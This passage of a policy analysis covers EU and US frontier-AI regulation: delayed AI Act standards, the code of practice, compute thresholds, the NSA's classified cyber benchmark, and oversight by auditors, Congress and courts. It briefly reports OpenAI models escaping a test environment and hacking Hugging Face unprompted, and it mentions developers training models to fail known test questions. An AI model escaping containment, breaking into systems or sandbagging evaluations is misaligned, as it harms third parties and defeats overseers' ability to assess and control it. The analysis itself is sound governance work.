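Fixed dates are easier for companies to plan around, but they bring back the original risk, since the duties will now start in December 2027 whether or not the standards exist. To prevent a third missed deadline, the preamble calls for the Commission to have the supporting material in place "in due time", which is a vague instruction.

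The sixteen-month delay also means that more products will start out exempt from the duties. If a company lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. (Systems for public authorities are treated separately.) Our CV company therefore has a good reason to launch early, though software changes often enough that the exemption may not last.

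Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, thinks the high-risk rules demand too much and argues that the Omnibus mostly gave Brussels more time without fixing them. That seems fair for the high-risk duties, since the new dates don't clarify what "appropriate" means.

Other parts of the Omnibus show that legislators can write detail themselves. It bans AI systems for making fake intimate images of real people without their consent, and for making child sexual abuse material. Its preamble lists which body parts count as intimate, excludes cartoons and medical simulations, and names about a dozen safeguards a provider might use. The rule still contains an open-ended standard, because a general image generator needs "reasonable and adequate" protections. But the ban did not have to wait for technical standards from JTC 21, and it has applied since 2 December 2026.

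### A code for the largest models

Article 55 of the Act covers general-purpose models "with systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. Their providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay" and keep the models secure. These requirements are as vague as any in Article 15. The Act provided for a voluntary code of practice to spell them out, due by 2 May 2025.

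The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, brought in independent experts to chair the drafting and published three drafts for comment. About a thousand participants from companies, universities and campaign groups took part. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late but three weeks before the duties began. Its chapter on safety and security replaces some of Article 55's wording with something an outsider could check:

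| What Article 55 requires | What the code requires |
|---|---|
| Assess systemic risks | Always examine four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over the model |
| Mitigate them | Define risk tiers in advance, based on what a model can do, and justify which level of risk is acceptable |
| Report serious incidents "without undue delay" | Send a first report within 2 days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm |

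The incident deadlines turn a standard into a rule, but each company writes its own risk tiers. Two developers could therefore test equally dangerous models and reach opposite conclusions about release. The AI Office can challenge a company's reasoning, but the code gives it no common threshold to cite. In that respect, a frontier developer is in much the same position as the firm selling CV software.

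More than twenty companies signed the code at the start, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Meta refused, and Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went well beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and objected to the rest, particularly on copyright. Refusing to sign doesn't exempt a company from Article 55, but means it has to show the AI Office some other adequate way of complying.

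Kaplan's complaint about uncertainty has some merit. The Commission presents the code as a practical tool comparable to harmonised standards, but it carries no presumption of conformity, so a signatory that follows it fully can still have to argue that it complied with the law. European Parliament Research found that the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026.

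The duties applied from August 2025, but for the first year the AI Office couldn't fine a model provider for breaking them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI products built on a model from the same corporate group, such as a company's chatbot that runs on its own model. If a national authority asks the AI Office to act on one of these products, it has four months to say whether it will and, if not, why.

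It isn't clear whether the AI Office has opened a formal case against a model provider. *Brussels Just Started Asking for Proof* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a 17 September meeting of the European AI Board, where member states coordinate, with enforcement priorities and recent AI incidents on the agenda. The agenda is thin evidence for the conclusion that Brinsa, a commentator, draws from it, which is that the regulator has a caseload. The Omnibus requires the Commission to give the office enough permanent staff with technical expertise, which suggests that legislators weren't sure it had them.

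### Why the code came first

The obvious explanation for the difference between the standards and the code is that the standards require consensus. The Commission describes standardisation as private, market-driven and consensus-based, and says it has no power to interfere with the technical content. It did urge JTC 21 to work faster. The AI Office ran the process for the code, and a small group of chairs could settle an argument by writing the next draft.

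The code also had to serve far fewer companies. Only a handful of developers build models above the Act's threshold, and most had already published safety policies that the chairs could borrow from. The high-risk standards have to work for thousands of firms, whose products range from exam software to medical devices. Kaplow's argument favours writing detailed rules when so many firms will use them, but the variety of their products makes the rules slow to write.

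A harmonised standard changes a company's legal position, so the Commission checks it line by line. The code has what the Omnibus calls "limited legal effect", and legislators used this as a reason to drop the formal approval step for future codes. The code was also quicker to write because it let companies decide how much risk is too much, which was the hardest question. JTC 21 could perhaps have finished sooner by doing the same, but its drafts would have had trouble meeting a checklist that forbids arbitrary choices.

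The Commission could bypass JTC 21, because Article 41 of the Act lets it write its own "common specifications" when standards are missing or inadequate. It told the Ombudsman that it was concerned about the delay but wasn't planning to use this power, and that it might issue guidance to fill the gap. It would reconsider if the finished standards were deficient. This approach keeps JTC 21's experts involved, but it also prolongs a wait that only the Commission could end.

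### Engineers and rights

A harder objection concerns who drafts the standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that the drafting bodies were secretive and dominated by large companies. The Ombudsman opened an inquiry that September. The Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* raises the concern that the drafters have to make wider discretionary choices about fundamental rights.

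Measuring bias involves such a choice. Suppose a CV tool shortlists 80% of qualified women, 80% of qualified men and no one else. If 200 women and 200 men apply, and 30 of the women and 50 of the men are qualified, it shortlists 24 women and 40 men. The tool is fair by one common measure, because qualified women and men have the same chance of being shortlisted. It is unfair by another, because a smaller share of the women who apply are shortlisted, and their lower rate of qualification may itself come from earlier discrimination. Choosing one measure for a standard means taking a position on what discrimination is, and knowing more about software doesn't settle that question.

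The two sides disagree about who is making these choices. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, an article on the campaign group's research, reports that 55% of 143 JTC 21 members represented companies or consultancies and 9% represented civil society. The Commission cites a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both could be true if some consultants described themselves as independent. Outsiders can't easily check, because the questionnaire results are behind a login, the membership list omits employers, and participants must not reveal one another's affiliations under the code of conduct.

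Defenders of the standards process argue that people who have never built an AI system will struggle to write a test for one, and that companies are the main users of the standards. Standards are also easier to revise than an Act. The Commission has to approve each text, and Parliament or any member state can then formally object. Consumer and trade union bodies take part with EU funding, and small businesses' representatives chair the group responsible for risk management and quality management. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act*, the consumer organisation ANEC contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning.

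These safeguards are probably enough for a method of testing cybersecurity. They are weaker for standards that affect rights, because most of them depend on people seeing the text in time. In 2016 the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, and in 2024 it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The Commission argues that the 2024 ruling covers only standards it has already cited in the Official Journal, and that releasing drafting papers would harm CEN and CENELEC commercially. Members of the public can comment during the enquiry, but they can't see who argued for what beforehand.

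The code of practice also involved a contested choice about rights. Discrimination isn't among the four risks that signatories must always examine. They only have to consider risks to fundamental rights when they look for risks beyond those four. Civil society groups objected during the drafting, which they could do because the drafts were public.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 with a finding of no maladministration, but asked the Commission to make the standards bodies' work more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). That would help outsiders argue about a draft but wouldn't change who writes it. The Commission could leave methods of measurement to JTC 21 and use common specifications for the questions about how much error or inequality the law tolerates, though it would then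 have to defend the answers itself.

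## Which frontier models are covered: published numbers and a classified test

The EU's code of practice is for developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, the threshold in the AI Act. American lawmakers have mostly used a threshold ten times as high. Section 3 of President Trump's June 2026 order, Executive Order 14409, relies instead on a classified test of hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet its threshold. Anyone can look up the published numbers, but better training methods have made them less useful within three years. The NSA can update its test as models change, but hardly anyone outside government can find out what it measures.

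### What the numbers count

A compute threshold applies a rule to models whose training takes more than a set number of multiplications and additions. A hypothetical company with 25,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would perform 10^19 a second in total. It would pass 10^25 on the twelfth day of training and reach 10^26 after 10 million seconds, or about 116 days.

A company knows how many chips it has and how long it plans to run them, so it can work out before training a model whether a rule based on computing power will apply. That was much of the appeal for lawmakers. Larger training runs had also tended to produce more capable models, and few companies could afford the largest runs, so a high threshold exempted universities and start-ups.

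President Biden's 2023 order set its reporting threshold at 10^26 training operations, more than any publicly known model had needed, so the duty was aimed at the next generation of models. Outside researchers estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4 had taken roughly 2 × 10^25. EU negotiators, who agreed on the AI Act a few weeks after the order, chose a threshold low enough to include GPT-4.

| Law | Threshold | Other conditions | Main duties above the threshold |
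|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 US order, revoked in 2025 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | None | Report training plans and safety tests to the Commerce Department |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The Commission can add models below it | Assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Heavier duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | Publish a safety framework and transparency reports, report critical incidents |
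| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26 | Annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |

New York's legislature first defined large developers by their spending on computing. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments replaced that with California's revenue threshold. Illinois also has a frontier AI law, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank's comparison of the three states' laws, groups them by their shared emphasis on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

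California's threshold of 10^26 operations leaves some doubt about which operations count. SB 53, as reproduced in the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or "other material modifications". It doesn't mention synthetic data, which is training material that an older model generates for a new one. The EU Act's preamble does count it. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 operations on the main run, 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 2 × 10^25 on synthetic data, the total is 11 × 10^25, just over California's threshold. Without the synthetic data, it is 9 × 10^25, just under.

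The duties are much less specific than the threshold. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill set no particular standards for what developers disclose. Developers must explain whether and how they assess catastrophic risks, defined as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

### Frontier models below the line

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (4 December 2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Some of those models advanced the frontier. This is the clearest sign so far that the 10^26 threshold has become outdated. Kaplan attributed most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, although computing power remains perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

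SB 53 counts reinforcement learning, so it matters whether Anthropic's figure does too. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish confirmed on social media that the figure includes it. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter, noted that "most" leaves room for exceptions, and thought that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold, and probably Opus 5.5 as well.

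A fixed computing threshold can quickly become outdated as methods improve. Suppose the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by three-quarters each year (an invented rate). A model that needed 64 × 10^26 operations in 2023 would need 16 × 10^26 in 2024, 4 × 10^26 in 2025 and 10^26 in 2026. A model just below the legal threshold of 10^26 in 2026 would be about as capable as one that used 64 times the threshold in 2023.

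In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, and he thought smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill with the same threshold of 10^26 training operations.

SB 53 also attaches duties to companies, which limits the damage. A company becomes a frontier developer once it has trained, or started to train, one model above the threshold. If Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable, Anthropic is still covered and still needs a published safety framework. But the duty to publish a transparency report applies to each new frontier model, so a Claude model below 10^26 wouldn't need one, however capable it was. Anthropic publishes reports on its models anyway, though a less careful company could legally skip them for models below the threshold.

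New companies are a bigger gap. A developer that used efficient methods from the start might build a very capable model without crossing 10^26 operations, and SB 53 would not cover it. backslashN worried that proposed international agreements have the same gap, because they would monitor the largest computing clusters on the assumption that nobody could build a dangerous model without one. One company's figures can't settle whether a new developer could do this, and Anthropic has methods that others may lack, though methods do spread.

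Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of Anthropic's training compute had typically been too high. This weakens a common argument for compute thresholds, which is that outsiders can check them. Whether a model exceeds the threshold usually isn't public, so outsiders had been estimating compute from chip purchases and model speed. Under SB 53, developers calculate the compute themselves.

### Who can move the number

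The EU's threshold is the easiest to correct. The Commission can change the 10^25 figure, and it can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk on other grounds, such as how many users it has. A developer whose model is above the threshold can also argue that the model poses no such risk. Some Claude models below the American threshold of 10^26 are probably above 10^25, though Anthropic has not published how far below 10^26 they are.

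In California only the Legislature can change the definition. The Department of Technology has to recommend updates by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. Its collection of public comments closed on 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's article. The statute lists what the department must weigh, including whether:

- developers can tell before training or release that the law will cover them
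- the test is simple to apply
- someone other than the developer can verify the result

All three favour counting operations over testing capabilities, since nobody can test a model before it exists. The department must also align its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as SB 53's purposes allow. The June order is neither a law nor a regulation, and California couldn't copy a classified threshold anyway.

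The department's choice matters outside the state. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, argues that California's decisions will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. New York has already adopted the same number as California.

Lowering the line to 10^25 would be simple, but it would probably bring in many models that are no longer near the frontier. In a 2025 Carnegie paper, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed replacing the model threshold with one based on how much a company spends on AI research. A spending test would still work as algorithms improve, because the leading companies will presumably spend heavily whatever their methods. Like the current law, it would miss a small company with a brilliant method.

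AI companies have proposed their own measure, loss, for slowing development rather than for deciding whom a law covers. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a loss of 2.0 has a perplexity of about 7.4, so its uncertainty about the next piece of text is roughly that of a choice among seven equally likely options. A loss of 1.8 gives a perplexity of about 6.

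In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's loss figures going back to GPT-3.5. He suggested that each laboratory could adopt common limits based on loss and other measures, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Kaplan responded by publishing Anthropic's figures.

A threshold based on loss would fix one fault of a compute threshold, because a developer with better algorithms would get a lower loss and so couldn't avoid coverage by using less compute. But developers measure loss after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches a model to write code and solve science problems. Two models with the same loss could therefore differ greatly in what they can do. Companies would also have to measure loss on the same text for the figures to be comparable,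 and an outsider would need access to the unfinished model to check them.

### Covered models and uncovered incidents

A law can cover a model without covering everything the model does. In 2026, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that California said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

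That threshold is based on physical harm, not compute. SB 53 lists the kinds of critical safety incident that developers must report, and loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Breaking into another company's systems normally injures nobody. The drafters turned out to have specified the wrong harm, which is the risk Kaplow described for anyone who writes a rule before seeing the cases. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Pho that signing the narrower one had been a mistake.

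OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law, which the company had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). On 18 September Governor Newsom signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which gave a state agency until 16 November to recommend changes, including a new definition of critical incidents that would cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

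The recommendations, published on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would have the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. Officials could order an emergency shutdown and cap recursive self-improvement, in which a model designs its own successor without human input. If the Legislature agrees, the 10^26 threshold would matter less for the baseline duties, because those would apply to all AI companies. The state would then have to decide what the baseline requires of very small companies.

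### The NSA's threshold

The June 2026 order covers "advanced cyber capabilities" but sets no numerical threshold for them. The text on the White House website gave three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified benchmark and set the score at which an AI model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a model qualifies after consulting other officials. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a note by the law firm Ropes & Gray, stresses that this decision belongs to an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology.

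The departments also had to design a voluntary review with AI developers, which works like this:

1. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies as covered.
2. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of strengthening the security of critical infrastructure.

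A draft of the order in May reportedly allowed 90 days. The final order sets a maximum of 30, so a developer that offered access for two days would comply. The 30 days are also counted back from the release to trusted partners, which may come well before the public release.

The order rules out using Section 3 to create any mandatory licence or permit for new models, but Breaking Defense (2026) reported that developers can't opt out of the NSA's assessment of whether a model is covered. It quoted Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, a technology think tank, who objected that "the NSA makes that call through a classified benchmark you can't see or contest". A developer may never learn its result, because the order tells officials to share assessments only "as appropriate". If a company refuses access before release, the NSA will presumably have to wait until it can use the model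 like any other customer.

Whether anyone can contest the label could matter even though the order attaches no duty to it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities. A company that had faced such a requirement would have good reason to care what the NSA thinks of its next model. The label could also help a company commercially, since another part of the order encourages agencies to give hospitals, local banks and utilities access to covered models.

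### A framework without a public text

The White House told reporters that the voluntary framework was complete by the deadline, according to The Next Web, a technology news site. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. The framework is unclassified, although the benchmark and threshold are classified. "Just because things are unclassified that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them", an official said.

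OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, and the administration said it was talking to many more companies. A staff-level meeting to go over the finished version with companies was due the next day. It isn't clear whether any developer has since offered a model for review or whether the NSA has labelled one.

The clearinghouse that the same order required was late, but the White House announced it and journalists could ask who belonged to it. The only public evidence that the framework is complete is the White House's statement that it is. Stanford's researchers declined to accept that kind of evidence on its own when they checked the 2023 order. The statement may well be true, since three companies saw a draft, but the public can't judge whether the departments wrote a detailed procedure or a short set of principles.

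### What secrecy protects

The best reason to classify the test is that publishing it would show foreign governments and criminals what American officials can and can't detect. Hickok (2026) concedes this in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, while opposing most of the order.

Secrecy also makes a test harder to game. Once questions are public, they end up in training data, and models then score well on them without being better at anything else. A developer that wanted to avoid the label could train a model to fail the known questions. Developers have little reason to do this now, because the label carries no legal duties and may bring some business. They would have much more reason if Congress attached obligations to the label, which is also when companies would most need a way to appeal.

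Test scores are noisier than a count of operations, so some labels will be wrong. If a hypothetical benchmark had 100 tasks and a model needed 50 successes to be covered, a model with a true success rate of 45% would still reach 50 in about 18% of attempts, and one with a rate of 55% would fall short in about 13%. The score also depends on the tools and time that testers give the model, and a stronger setup might add more points than the gap between two models. A developer that could see the method could point out such errors, but under the order it may not know that there is a score.

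Hickok's main complaint is that the order also leaves out others who might check the process. It requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the Government Accountability Office no role, and Hickok sees no way to get the criteria or results through freedom of information requests. Smaller AI companies and academic researchers can't learn where the threshold is or whether the NSA applies it consistently. Hickok contrasts this with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where agencies publish criteria and leave records that courts and journalists can examine later. The order also contains the usual clause denying anyone a right to enforce it in court.

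The comparison with drugs is slightly unfair, because publishing the criteria for a safe medicine doesn't help anyone make a dangerous one. But secrecy is much easier to justify for the test questions than for everything else. Exam boards keep their questions secret and still publish the syllabus, the pass mark and the appeals procedure. The NSA could describe in words what a covered model can do, and publish the number of models it has tested and labelled and a procedure for developers to request a second test. A foreign intelligence service would learn little from any of that.

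Publishing the framework would give away even less, because it is unclassified and concerns how companies and officials deal with each other. The White House could remove any commercial details.

Hickok reports that, days after the order, the administration asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the renamed AI Safety Institute, to stop publishing its assessments of models. Outsiders could have used those assessments to compare, at least roughly, the NSA's view of a model with a civilian one.

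### Risks that a hacking test leaves out

A trigger based only on hacking skill will miss models that are dangerous for other reasons. For example, a model could give expert help with a pathogen but never become a covered frontier model because it is mediocre at finding software flaws. The 2023 order partly addressed this by setting a threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological data. California's September order mentions apparent attempts to use AI products to create bioweapons.

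The EU's code of practice makes companies examine manipulation and loss of human control as well as weapons and cyberattacks. Loss of control overlaps with hacking, because a model needs some of the same skills to break out of a test environment. The NSA's benchmark would probably flag the kind of model that hacked Hugging Face. But it measures what a model can do when testers ask, and those models hacked Hugging Face when nobody had asked them to. The benchmark would not distinguish a covered model with that tendency from one without it.

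Hickok adds privacy and civil liberties to the list of omissions. The order treats data mostly as something criminals steal and doesn't address the personal information that developers collect to train models. Harms to privacy and civil liberties don't depend on whether a model is at the frontier, so a different law would probably handle them better.

The Congressional Research Service sees the narrower focus as part of a wider shift from the safety of AI systems towards security against attacks. It also lists three ways the voluntary review could miss risks even within cybersecurity: major developers might decline to take part, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days might be too short to find them. A compute threshold is a poor way to identify any particular danger, but using one doesn't require predicting which danger will matter.

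### Coverage in Congress and the meaning of "super intelligence"

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, would require government testing of systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 would not have been covered.

The Congressional Research Service points to two other proposals. The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act of 2025 would require evaluation before deployment for AI with certain uses, such as decisions about jobs, housing or credit. Coverage depends on use rather than training compute, so the act could cover a small hiring tool but not a huge chatbot. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, still a discussion draft in the summer, would set up transparency and assessment frameworks and security testing for frontier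 models.

State experience suggests that modest rules are more likely to pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think tank's comparison of state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while those that became law were modest and mirrored what companies already did. It also warned that disagreements over definitions and scope, which can look minor, have often held up legislation.

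The White House's *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), the order of 29 September, directs agencies to replace "AI" with "SI" but does not change what the government regulates. As Stanciuc reported, the order defines super intelligence as whatever US law already defines as AI, and exempts existing rules, contracts and grants. Pages of the document that Trump posted carried the signatures of six technology executives, including the heads of Google, Anthropic and Meta.

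Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, had until 28 November to draft a definition for Congress and to advise whether it should replace the one in the statute. It isn't clear whether he has delivered anything. If the draft only changes the name, it won't affect which systems are covered. But AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a system that outperforms people at almost everything. If Congress put that meaning into the statute, every law that borrows the statute's definition would cover far fewer systems and exclude most of the software that agencies use today.

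## How auditors, legislators and courts check agencies given vague orders

Even when everyone agrees which systems an order covers, someone has to check whether the agency obeyed it. In Washington, the main outside bodies that do this are GAO, congressional committees and the federal courts. An auditor needs a criterion, a description of what the agency should have done, to compare with what it did. A committee can work with less because it can call in an official and ask. A judge needs more than an auditor does, because someone entitled to sue has to show that the agency broke a legal duty.

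### Auditors and their yardsticks

In September 2025 GAO published a list of the AI requirements then in force across the federal government. It reviewed five laws, six executive orders and three OMB memoranda and found 94 requirements, of which 51 applied to agencies generally and 15 to OMB. The list gives the source and responsible official for each requirement, and a due date for all but 50, which are marked "No due date".

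The count of 50 requirements without deadlines makes the rules look looser than they are. It includes the seven safeguards for high-impact AI, although a separate entry gives agencies until April 2026 to document them. Others are duties that don't suit a deadline, such as market research before buying an AI system. But some are open-ended, including the old instruction to budget an "appropriate" amount for AI research.

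The total of 94 is also slightly inflated. It counts the AI use case inventory three times, under a 2020 order, a 2022 law and OMB's 2025 memorandum. It also includes a requirement that a White House committee advise the National Council for the American Worker, which no longer exists. GAO kept that requirement because the order containing it is still in effect.

GAO did not check whether agencies had met the 94 requirements. In December 2023 it had done so for the earlier directives, and made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies. Only five of the 20 inventories it examined were complete, and two included software that the agencies later decided wasn't AI. Eight of the agencies told GAO they aimed to finish most of their fixes by January 2025. By July 2025 none of the eight had carried out a recommendation, and only four of the 35 were done.

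One of the four recommendations that GAO counted as completed is doubtful. Order 13960 required OMB to publish a roadmap. OMB argued that President Biden's 2023 order met this requirement, and GAO accepted the argument in July 2024. Six months later President Trump revoked the 2023 order, but GAO kept its count of completed recommendations at four.

These agencies mostly knew what they were required to do. This was less clear under M-21-06, the OMB memorandum on regulating AI, because the list of agencies that had to write plans was missing. GAO recommended that the White House science office send out the list. The office disagreed, and GAO had received no update by July 2024.

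GAO faulted four departments (Agriculture, Homeland Security, Interior and Transportation) and told them to review their powers and write a plan. Transportation sent OMB its plan in April 2024, almost three years late. In 2022, the Stanford researchers had found no published plan from 12 of the 15 executive departments. Those 12 included the Defense Department, which GAO left out of its review, and seven others that GAO did not fault. Some of the seven may have written plans after the Stanford count, or GAO may have accepted that the memorandum didn't apply to them. Nobody can say which count is right because the White House never issued the list.

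An auditor can also set its own criteria when a directive has none. OMB's 2025 memorandum told agencies to update their privacy policies for AI by 29 December 2025 but didn't specify which risks to consider. For a review published in March 2026, GAO brought together 12 experts for three days, and they identified 13 challenges in protecting privacy. GAO picked the ten that OMB could act on and found that OMB's guidance fully addressed two and partially addressed eight.

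These ratings are hard to interpret. Guidance that covers a tenth of a challenge and guidance that covers nine-tenths would both count as partial. One of the two full marks was for workforce skills, partly because OMB "strongly encouraged" agencies to recruit technical staff. GAO rated what the guidance covered, so the full mark doesn't mean that agencies have the staff. OMB could also object that it never agreed to the panel's list, and the panel itself suggested flexible principles that would stay relevant as AI changes. But OMB gave no comments, and GAO's *Information Security*, a running list of its recommendations, shows both of the review's recommendations as open.

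The Pentagon gave GAO more specific commitments to audit. In 2022 the department divided its commitment to "Responsible AI" into 64 lines of effort and assigned each to an office. EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 were unfinished in April 2026. The department's six broad principles were much harder to audit. GAO asked ten parts of the department about one AI use each, and four replied that no requirements for their system matched the principles. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system's outputs after deployment. Ten cases are too few to show how common these problems are among the department's 378 or more AI uses.

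The Pentagon's council on Responsible AI stopped meeting between late 2024 and August 2025. It had no charter setting how often it should meet, so the gap broke no rule. EconoTimes reports that the division responsible had filled three of its ten posts. In October 2026 GAO recommended that the department define the council's duties and meeting frequency, and that it address its staffing needs. The department agreed with both recommendations.

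Staff don't always fill a gap in policy, even when nobody opposes the work. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) looked at how four agencies buy AI and recommended that they collect and apply lessons from past purchases. According to Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition, GAO finds* (2026), officials said they hadn't done so because agency policies didn't prompt them to. That is a convenient excuse, but all four agencies agreed to change the policies.

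GAO can't make anyone act on its recommendations. In the Pentagon review, it suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out earlier ones.

### What committees do with a loose order

Unlike an auditor, a legislative committee can question an agency's choices under a vague order without having to prove that the agency broke its instructions. It can ask the official in charge why the agency chose one approach over another, and hint at what the committee would prefer.

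Benn tested whether committees behave this way, using 1,420 executive orders issued between 1970 and 2021 and 362 congressional hearings on how agencies were carrying them out. Orders that gave agencies more authority and more freedom drew more hearings. The pattern held whether or not the president's party controlled Congress, so partisan hostility probably isn't the main reason. Benn argues that a committee that dislikes an order has to change the law or persuade the president if the order fixes every detail, but if the agency is still deciding, pressure on the agency may be enough.

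The finding is a correlation, and important orders may both give agencies more to do and attract more attention. It also doesn't show that hearings make agencies do better work, since committee members may want a project in their own state more than they want the order carried out well. Vague orders are more likely than precise ones to get a hearing, but there were only about seven hearings a year, or one for every four orders, so most orders probably never got one.

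Congress can also put a duty created by executive order into a statute, which a president can't cancel as he can an order. Order 13960 required agencies to publish AI inventories, but in 2022 the Stanford researchers couldn't find one for nearly half of the agencies known to use AI. In December 2022 Congress put the duty into the Advancing American AI Act, part of the defence authorisation for 2023. The Act directed OMB's director to require an inventory from each agency by February 2023 and to keep requiring it for five years.

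The Act requires agencies to share and publish their inventories only "to the extent practicable", and the director decides how. The duty expires in early 2028, while the order has no end date.

Congress designed a better check for another task in the same Act, which was to ensure that AI contracts protect privacy and government data. OMB's director had to brief committees every quarter until OMB had a way of doing this, and once a year afterwards. OMB therefore had to keep explaining any delay, and could make the briefings less frequent by finishing the job.

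### What a judge can enforce

Order 13960 contains the usual clause denying anyone a right to enforce an executive order in court, so a citizen who wants to read a missing inventory can't sue under the order. A company can still argue in court that an agency broke a statute or the Constitution in carrying out an order. A software vendor with a free-speech objection to the "woke AI" order would have to sue on those grounds.

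Putting a duty into a statute removes this obstacle but leaves others. In 2004 the Supreme Court considered a law that required the Bureau of Land Management to keep certain land in Utah suitable for preservation as wilderness. Environmental groups had sued because the bureau was letting off-road vehicles damage the land. The Court ruled unanimously that judges can compel an agency only to take a discrete action that the law requires. This law required the bureau to meet the goal but let it choose the means, so there was no particular act for a judge to order.

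By that test, a judge could have ordered the Office of Personnel Management to create the job category for AI specialists that it was required to create by July 2022, but could have done little to enforce GSA's duty to "facilitate the adoption" of AI. Even when a duty is precise, the person suing has to show some harm. In 2017 a federal appeals court rejected a privacy group's request that a presidential commission assess the privacy risks of collecting voter data, because the group had not shown that the missing assessment injured it. Someone who only wants to see a missing AI inventory might have the same problem.

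In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), fishing companies challenged a federal rule that made herring boats pay for the observers they had to carry. The statute didn't clearly address who should pay. Since a 1984 case known as *Chevron*, judges had accepted an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute as long as it was reasonable. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, and judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, though they can still find an agency's reasoning persuasive.

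The change affects some vague terms more than others. Suppose Congress required AI developers to report certain incidents to the Commerce Department, and Commerce decided that these included a model breaking into another company's network.

| Wording of the invented law | The judge's question before 2024 | The judge's question now |
|---|---|---|
| "serious incidents" | Is Commerce's reading reasonable? | What is the best reading? |
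| "incidents that the Secretary determines to be serious" | Did the Secretary stay within the law and give sound reasons? | Much the same |

A drafter who wants an agency to settle a question can still leave it open, but it is now much safer to say in the statute that the agency decides. In *Loper Bright* the Court accepted that Congress may also give an agency flexibility with words such as "appropriate" or "reasonable".

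This matters when an agency uses an old statute to regulate companies, but it doesn't affect orders and memoranda that only tell officials how to run their own agencies. An agency that regulates this way on a large scale also has to satisfy the major questions doctrine, under which judges expect clear permission from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance. Mark and Scher (2025) conclude in *Governing AI R&D* that Congress would have to pass new legislation before an agency could require approval for releasing AI models. They think the specificity of such a scheme will help determine whether it survives in court. They also worry that even with a new law, the ordinary procedure for writing regulations may be too slow for AI.

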